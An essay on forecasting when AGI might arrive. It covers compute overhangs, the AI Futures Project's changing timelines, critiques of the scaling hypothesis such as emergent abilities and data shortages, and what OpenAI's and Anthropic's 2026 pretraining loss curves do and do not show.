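In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) worried that GPT-3 had revealed a milder overhang, which existed because companies had not believed that scaling worked. GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars, while the largest technology companies each spent billions a year on research, so Jones expected projects a hundred times larger within months. Scaling up took longer than he expected. GPT-4, which used roughly 65 times GPT-3's compute, finished training in 2022, and companies used up the spare capacity over several generations of models.

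A pause in AI development could also create an overhang. If governments stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving methods, the first run after the pause could be much larger than the last one before it.

### If the compute slows before AGI arrives

Growth in compute could also slow before it reaches the level AGI requires. Fourfold growth a year is much faster than the fall in the price of computation, so most of it has to come from higher spending, which has a ceiling. Patel's believer estimated that 1% of world GDP would buy about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. At fourfold growth a year from 2022, compute would reach that level in less than seven years, by 2029. Cheaper chips would postpone the ceiling by a year or two. After that, compute can grow only about as fast as computation gets cheaper and the economy expands, unless people agree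 to spend a larger share of GDP.

If the gap in 2023 is nine orders of magnitude, and compute grows fourfold a year until 2030 and 1.4-fold a year after that, AGI arrives in 2063. The first seven years cover 4.2 orders, and the other 4.8 take 33 years. Without the slowdown, AGI would arrive in 2038. If better methods also provide a sixfold gain every year, the gap closes before the slowdown starts. But slower compute growth would probably slow progress in methods too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

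A forecaster who expects this should give each year before 2030 a fairly high chance of AGI and each later year a much lower one. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published a forecast with this shape for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance only by October 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

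### AI 2027 and the dates its authors gave later

Kokotajlo and Lifland are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI research becomes automated during 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. When they published it in April 2025, 2027 was their most likely single year, but their medians were later, as is normal for a forecast with a long tail. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that others in the group had medians as late as the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

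Several newspapers reported in the winter of 2025–26 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that they had compared the year he considered most likely in 2025 with a later median. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast on the project's website that used Lifland's assumptions. The correction includes both men's medians for AGI, which they define more strictly than usual, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

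| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2021 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were 31 years apart, although both had seen GPT-3. The gap later shrank to about four years, almost entirely because Lifland changed his forecast. Kokotajlo had put AGI at around 2050 in early 2020, but by that November he gave a 50% chance that humanity would pass a "point of no return" by 2030.

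Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this figure to 75%. At 65%, the period between full automation of coding and superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which alone would make the pace slower still, but automated research might make up for it.

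### Measuring the gap in AI's effect on programmers

By August 2026 the group was using a method that needs no estimate of the human brain's compute. Its simplest form again divides a gap by a growth rate, but here the quantity that grows is the extra speed AI gives programmers (the speed-up minus one). Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

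The projected date depends a good deal on the initial speed-up from AI. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in an April survey. Starting from that figure, with a doubling time of three and a half months, gives a date around May 2027. A METR study found speed-ups of only 4% to 20%, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 4% and keeping the five-month doubling time gives the spring of 2030.

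The full model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* can use this speed-up, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, or AI companies' revenue to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became a little more confident. The methods are not fully independent, since each extends a recent trend that depends on the same AI models, and the group may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, as the post acknowledges. Kokotajlo's final median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. All the group's forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically possible.

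Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The group inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

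All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on, by itself, than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the AI researcher. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave an earlier median of February 2027, partly because its formula has a growth rate that rises as AI speeds up research.

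### What other forecasters expected in late 2026

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the last step, because METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is not evidence that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that dominates every field. People with long timelines mostly doubt this step, because an AI may need data from areas of work that AI companies cannot easily observe. Tadepalli also thinks that growth in the compute available for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, part of the faster progress depends on buying chips and would slow if purchases slowed.

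Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. Patel also changed his 2023 forecast, which was 70% by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI research will be automated. In 2023, the believer's case rested mainly on larger models.

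Ege Erdil, another forecaster, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability justified having a plan. A median of 2040 is therefore compatible with thinking that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion in the next two years.

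The largest survey of researchers gives later dates, but it is three years old. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of all occupations, the date was 2116. A 69-year gap between such similar-sounding questions suggests many of the answers were not based on a worked-out model.

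Recent experience is a reason to move the survey's dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who most underestimated it. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This is evidence about how fast AI improves over a year or two, and a forecaster could predict that correctly and still be wrong about how much remains to be done.

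The range of dates matters more for some kinds of alignment research than for others. A two-year project that starts in December 2026 would end too late if AI surpasses top experts in 2027, but in time if that happens in 2030. One of Nate Soares's 25-year projects would end in 2051, later than even the survey's date of 2047.

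## 2021 to 2025: objections to the claim that scaling is enough

Most critics of the scaling hypothesis accepted that loss falls predictably as compute grows. They doubted that lower loss brings more general ability (premise 2), or that this continues up to human level with the compute and data people can obtain (premise 3). A few went further and argued that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data, or that AGI needs an algorithm nobody has found.

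### Whether models get smarter fast enough to matter

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted most of the argument, including that loss would keep falling, perhaps all the way to the true unpredictability of text, and that a model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of human abilities. But nostalgebraist objected that the argument left out how much compute these gains would require. If ten times the compute makes a model noticeably smarter, we can learn something about the near future from the scaling laws, but if it takes 10^100 times, we can't. The most important abilities might even depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

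Enthusiasts usually answered that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2. The blogger nostalgebraist thought that OpenAI's tests could not show this. A language model learns to predict how texts continue, including texts by people who make mistakes, so a prompt tests both whether the model can do a task and whether it has guessed which task the user wants. Larger models are better at both. GPT-3 translated French better after seeing some examples, but a hundred sentences are too few to teach anyone French. Experiments by another blogger, janus, suggested that the examples mostly showed the model that the user wanted a translation.

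Training a language model further on a task is a fairer test of its ability, because the training rewards good performance, as food at the end of a maze does for a mouse. After such training, BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3 did from prompts. Either the prompts hid most of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added very little, and nostalgebraist wrote that no one knew which. Before publication, nostalgebraist added a note withdrawing this claim, because a paper from March 2021 had described a suitable test for GPT models, but still knew of no results from such a test on very large ones.

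The post predicted that larger models would be useful but banal, making the same mistakes less often without being smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. That prediction was wrong about the systems developers went on to build, which now do original research in mathematics. But those systems were also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that lower loss alone would have been enough. Anyone who wants to get a date from a scaling law still has to answer the question about the rate.

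### Sudden abilities and the choice of measure

nostalgebraist also thought that scaling improves nearly every skill gradually, even when it seems to happen in stages. OpenAI had published a graph in which small models gave George Washington as the answer whether the question was about the first president or the second, and only models with billions of parameters told the two apart. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents and looked at how they ranked the possible next names. The smaller ones often had the right name in their top ten, though not in first place. They knew something about the order of the presidents, but a test that counted only first guesses could not detect it.

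*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the reported jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

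If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Accuracy per digit rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the share of fully correct answers rises by 5 percentage points at the first step and 26 at the last. The ability to add will therefore seem to appear rather suddenly if a researcher counts only correct sums, but to improve steadily if they count wrong digits.

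Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. They also created a sudden "ability" in networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only when the network got several characters in a row right.

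"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" did not claim that emergent abilities never happen. Strict scoring is often appropriate, since an accountant has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five. A sudden jump in the strict score matters to users even if it comes from steady improvement. Encouragingly, someone who tracks that improvement might be able to predict the jump.

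Other researchers found jumps that remained when the measure changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did equally well, whatever their size and however much text they were trained on. This is good evidence for premise 2, at least for models that share an architecture and a training set. But on four of the tests, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when the team measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, which can change by any small amount. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*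 (2025), a survey, also disputes that the jumps "evaporate", and lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where they remain under other measures.

A smooth measure may not make an ability predictable either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right answer, from 2% to 4%, but raises the probability of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before. In one science test, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the team compared the right answer with the other options, this was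 true of only 40%, and marking each answer as right or wrong lowered the figure further.

Forecasting has improved since then, but not enough to settle the matter. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study in which smooth measures made five standard benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models with 0.01% of the target compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of abilities a challenge. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size can differ in whether they acquire an ability, depending on the random numbers they start with. It also describes a hypothesis that would reconcile this with smooth scaling laws, in which a model learns a great many separate skills, each abruptly, and their average looks like a smooth curve.

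Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the scaling hypothesis doesn't predict which abilities larger models will gain, or when. The claim that loss will keep falling is testable, because the curve could flatten, but the claim that larger models will eventually gain some new ability is compatible with almost any result. They want supporters to publish in advance which abilities they expect and at what scale. They also doubt that existing tests measure intelligence in machines. IQ tests are informative about people because people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others. Language models' scores lack this pattern, so reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 mean very little.

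This is a fair criticism of the version they examine, but premise 2 does not need abilities to be unpredictable. Du and colleagues' threshold, for example, is easy to test, because a similar model with a loss of 1.9 that still guessed at random would refute it. And if AGI means matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks, researchers can test for it with those tasks, even without a theory of machine intelligence.

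### Methods that work well and then stop

In early 2023, AI safety researcher Joar Skalse listed arguments against strong scaling. Skalse was very uncertain about the conclusion and mainly wanted the arguments to be better known.

One of these objections shows that the usual argument for scaling would also justify methods that could never work in practice. A program could store all the text it has ever seen and predict the next word by looking up what most often came next. With enough text, this program would also reach the lowest possible loss, but nobody thinks it is a practical route to AGI. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible sequences of 20 words, and the program learns nothing about one sequence from seeing another. As nostalgebraist had also argued, it isn't enough to show that a method would succeed eventually.

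Skalse also pointed out that a method can solve an easy version of a problem and be useless for the full version, so steady progress doesn't show that the method will eventually succeed. Decision trees, which classify things by asking a series of simple questions, can get 45% of the pictures in a standard test right, but nobody can get them to 99%. Searching through possible moves with some clever shortcuts was enough to beat every human at chess but not at Go. GPT-3 might have a similar limitation, since it could play decent chess but could not find its way through a maze of about five positions that a user described in words. That suggests it had memorised a lot of chess and had not learned to search. Networks also tend to lose what they learned before when they train on new material.

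A commenter objected that several of these arguments would also show that people aren't intelligent, since people can play chess but can't fold a protein in their heads, and they often forget things. Skalse answered that a brain is not a blank network trained by gradient descent, so the two might have different limits. That is possible, but it is not yet a reason to think that networks have a limit below human level. The examples show that promising methods often stall, which is a good reason not to be confident, but they don't help predict which ones will. In *Will scaling work*, Patel's believer asks why there should be a barrier between mediocre and advanced reasoning when there was none before common sense or early reasoning.

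### The shortage of text

In *AI scaling myths*, published in AI Snake Oil in June 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave scaling alone "virtually no chance" of leading to AGI. They thought that language models might learn only the kinds of task that appear in their training data. If so, more data stops helping once it adds no new kinds of task.

They also thought that developers were close to running out of good data. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video. If people talked through all of it at 150 words a minute, a transcript would have more than 20 trillion words. But most of the videos are music, still images or game footage, and removing duplicates and poor material would probably cut what is left by another factor of ten. Meta's Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion tokens. There is always more text, but each additional batch costs more, and a company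 can decide that it isn't worth the price. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in a similar way in the 2000s, as did airliner speeds in the 1970s. Both had risen for decades, and nothing in the trend showed that it was about to end.

The obvious solution is for models to produce their own training data. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without training on human games. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to work only in exceptional areas, possibly including programming, because most tasks, unlike Go, don't take place in a closed world with clear rules.

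Patel's sceptic had made a similar case six months earlier. GPT-4 had been trained on as much text as a person could take in over 20,000 years and was still mediocre at reasoning, so the sceptic saw little reason to expect that two billion years' worth would make it good. That is 100,000 times as much text, which matches the shortage in the sceptic's estimate of 10^35 FLOP. The sceptic also said nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could give a model new abilities rather than bring out ones it already had. The believer replied that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model succeeds occasionally. If a model finds one proof in 100 attempts, developers can reward that attempt. The success rate then rises to 10 in 100 and later to 90, and they can move on to harder problems.

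Developers of reasoning models later did roughly this, starting with mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for therefore turned out to be very important. This doesn't refute their claim about scaling alone, because training on checked answers adds something to pretraining, though it isn't a new basic idea.

The believer in *Will scaling work* has a more fundamental reply to the data objection. If lack of text is the only obstacle, then on a planet with a much bigger internet, a program whose basic structure fits in a few hundred lines of code would have produced a human-level mind. That would mean intelligence is surprisingly easy to make.

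This reply is right about one sense of "easy". Text would be like Bohr's uranium. AGI would be easy in ideas but hard in resources, and its date would depend on how quickly people could find a substitute for the missing text. But the reply gets weaker the bigger the internet would need to be. Skalse's lookup program would also work with enough text, and nobody concludes from this that intelligence is easy. A 100,000-fold shortage is enormous for a company that needs to buy text, but it is far smaller than 10^80. If the sceptic's estimate is correct, the networks had found a method far better than memorising, though much less efficient than whatever people do.

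### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Some critics argued that building a human-like AI is too hard for any learning method. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) presented this as a mathematical theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, trying to build such an AI under idealised conditions from examples of what people do. They argued that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard in the real world.

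The examples are pairs of a situation and a human behaviour, which Ingenia draws from a probability distribution D. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let B_s be the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Given a number K, she has to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where n is the size of the description of the situation. The fraction on the right is what she would get by choosing behaviours at random. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Her method may also fail most of the time, provided that its chance of success stays above a similar limit.

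The theorem is that no tractable method can do even this. A method is tractable here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof, outlined roughly below, uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which complexity theorists already consider intractable.

1. Somebody supplies a stream of questions with yes-or-no answers, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short program exists that answers all of them correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which.
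2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. She runs it on the stream and tests the resulting program on new questions.
3. If her program beats the coin, the perfect program must exist. If she keeps failing, it almost certainly doesn't.
4. So a fast learning method would also be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. No such way exists, so neither does the method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found the error in step 2. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the stream in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on an arbitrary stream. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

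The difference is large because human behaviour has so much structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so that nobody can work backwards, are easy to generate and practically impossible to learn, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. Guerzhoy also points out that the proof never uses any fact about people. The same steps, applied to the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, would show that no computer can learn to label them, but neural networks have done so since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

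Any learning method finds some patterns more easily than others. This tendency is called its inductive bias, and a method with the right bias can learn quickly where a blind search would fail. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits pictures. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that no inductive bias helps enough in learning it.

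The hard cases might lie within human behaviour, since people can carry out complicated algorithms and some of those may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that data which includes their working may be much easier to learn from. No method can learn to predict the result of encrypting a message with a secret random key, but this is irrelevant to AGI. The argument does not show that AGI is tractable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Premise 3 remains an empirical question.

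Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, and that no model we can build captures how such systems behave. But people cannot predict complex systems perfectly either, so a machine does not need to do so to match them at cognitive tasks. Their complaint that test questions have leaked into training data is better, but it is a reason to distrust certain scores and has no bearing on whether AGI is possible.

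### An algorithm that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes expects language models to stop short of AGI for a different reason. He thinks the missing paradigm is a compact algorithm like the brain's, which would take little compute to run once somebody found it. Unlike Jacob Cannell, who had a similar view of the brain, Byrnes doesn't think deep learning already supplies this algorithm.

The shortage of text gives this view some support. Children learn to talk after hearing far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so a much more efficient way of learning exists, though it doesn't have to be a better algorithm. Patel's believer suggests that evolution did much of the learning in advance and stored a compressed version of the result in the genome. If so, a language model might need so much text partly because it has to learn what children inherit.

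If Byrnes is right, the date of AGI depends on when somebody thinks of the right algorithm. Forecasts that count orders of magnitude of compute can't predict that, and neither can trends in chips or spending. There may already be plenty of compute. Better language models would be evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that they help people look for the algorithm.

The warning time would also be very short once somebody had the idea. Even at the top of Byrnes's range of 0 to 30 person-years, thirty people could turn a seemingly irrelevant system into a superintelligence in a year, perhaps without anyone else noticing. Rules that apply only to giant training runs might not cover their work. Alignment researchers might have more years to prepare than if scaling were enough, but almost nothing to test.

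Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years is the weakest part of his case. New methods usually start out worse than the mature ones they replace, and then need years of engineering. Getting from the first Transformer to GPT-3 took three years and a huge increase in compute. A new algorithm might develop just as slowly, which would give everybody else time to notice it. Neither Byrnes's figure nor the far larger one in *AI 2027* has a close precedent. Even if Byrnes is right that an algorithm is missing, the wait could be shorter than he expects if AI systems become good enough at research to find it themselves.

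### Expert opinion in 2025

Doubts about scaling were common in 2025. In February, a commentary in Fortune (2025) traced the first signs of a scaling limit to remarks made the previous November by people in the industry, including the investor Marc Andreessen. In March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, released a survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Ilya Sutskever's remarks about an age of research followed in November.

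These opinions are about scaling up the methods that existed at the time. A researcher could agree with the 76% whether they think AGI needs only one or two modest additions or a completely new theory of intelligence. The faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026 is evidence against a wall, though better methods may be partly responsible.

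## 2026: whether recent progress came from scale or from new ideas

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which AI companies normally keep secret. Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later. Loss was still falling at both companies, so pretraining was still yielding improvements. It is much harder to tell from the curves why it was falling.

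### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one fits the lines, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

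Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. Under a power law, the same increase in compute reduces loss by slightly less each time, so the curve should gradually flatten if compute grows steadily. For it to bend downwards, compute or methods must have started to improve much faster, or something must have held OpenAI back before.

OpenAI's graph plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see training compute on the horizontal axis instead. If all 13 models lay on one smooth curve, scale would explain the progress. If the later models lay below the curve through the earlier ones, that would mean OpenAI had found better methods.

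Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions that Toby Ord is worried about it, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. This might have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't explain a bend in 2026. Recent models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that the losses of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. That makes this concern less serious, at least for open models.

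### Was OpenAI catching up?

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, offers a less dramatic explanation. On this account, OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had two years of ordinary improvements to apply and a lot of unused compute. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last, before GPT-6.2 Astra. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

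A rough calculation supports gw. If OpenAI fell behind and then caught up, its average progress should look ordinary. Its loss fell at 0.022 a year for two years and then at 0.156 a year for nine months. That is a total of 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, or about 0.06 a year. The scaling law for GPT-3 predicts that fourfold yearly growth in compute lowers the loss by about 6% a year, which is also a little under 0.06 because OpenAI's loss was around 0.9. The close match is partly luck, because OpenAI fitted that law to web text, and code is more predictable. But it suggests that the two slow years need explaining at least as much as the fast nine months.

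Anthropic's curve fits this explanation only in part. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that some of the difference between the companies may arise because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A backlog at OpenAI would produce that contrast, but it can't explain Anthropic's apparent speedup. The backlog also shows no obvious sign of running out, since OpenAI's newest internal model, which METR left out of its fit, has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

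Even if gw is right, scale alone did not cause the bend. OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at the same time as it increased compute, and that research consists of ideas, although probably small ones.

### GPT-4o and o3

The loss curves also leave out a large part of what changed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his reply to OpenAI, Jared Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of the figures.

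| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Main difference from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Larger model |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | More reinforcement learning for reasoning |

If these losses are in nats, GPT-4o typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40.5%, and o3's base model gave it 40.6%, a difference too small to notice. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The best models were gaining about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's version of the index, so this is more than a year of progress at the usual rate. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but different scores, though the gaps were smaller (130, 133 and 140).

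Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Some also comes from compute spent when the model is used, since o3 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning arrived within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

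Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points, mostly by being larger. A better base model also succeeds at more tasks, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward.

Whether o3 supports the scaling hypothesis depends on what is being scaled. o3 did not come from a larger pretrained network, so it is evidence against the narrowest reading of the strong scaling hypothesis. But reinforcement learning, the method used to train it, is decades old. OpenAI's contribution was to make it work on language models with a lot of compute, using problems whose answers a computer can check. That took real research but did not require discovering a new principle of intelligence.

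### Two accelerations at different times

Epoch AI compared several ways of fitting a curve to progress, testing how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best fit was one straight line for models without reasoning and another for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast after a one-off jump. Those three measures were concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like that.

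AI capabilities improved faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching change in trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had introduced METR's index in November.

In December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. The indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so scores depend on both, and the mixture has varied across OpenAI's models over the years. In an example with invented numbers, a company's models might gain 16 index points a year, with 2 from better prediction and 14 from better use of tokens in 2025, then 10 and 6 in 2026. The loss curve would bend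 sharply while the index continued in a straight line.

This is a hypothesis, and METR published it as a note that had received less review than its reports. It explains the missing break only if progress in the use of tokens slowed just as pretraining sped up. That would be a strange coincidence unless OpenAI had moved people and compute from work on token use to pretraining, which it may well have done.

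Ivanov's study gives a better estimate of the two contributions. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so roughly half of the progress (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%) is not reflected in lower loss.

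That result supports premise 2, since loss predicts ability well among models of the same age. But a forecast based only on loss would miss about half of the progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. Kaplan objects that companies could change the measured loss by adjusting their training or the test, and that such a limit ignores reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and would push companies towards it.

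### Models that used less compute than expected

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper with him, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported McCandlish's statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

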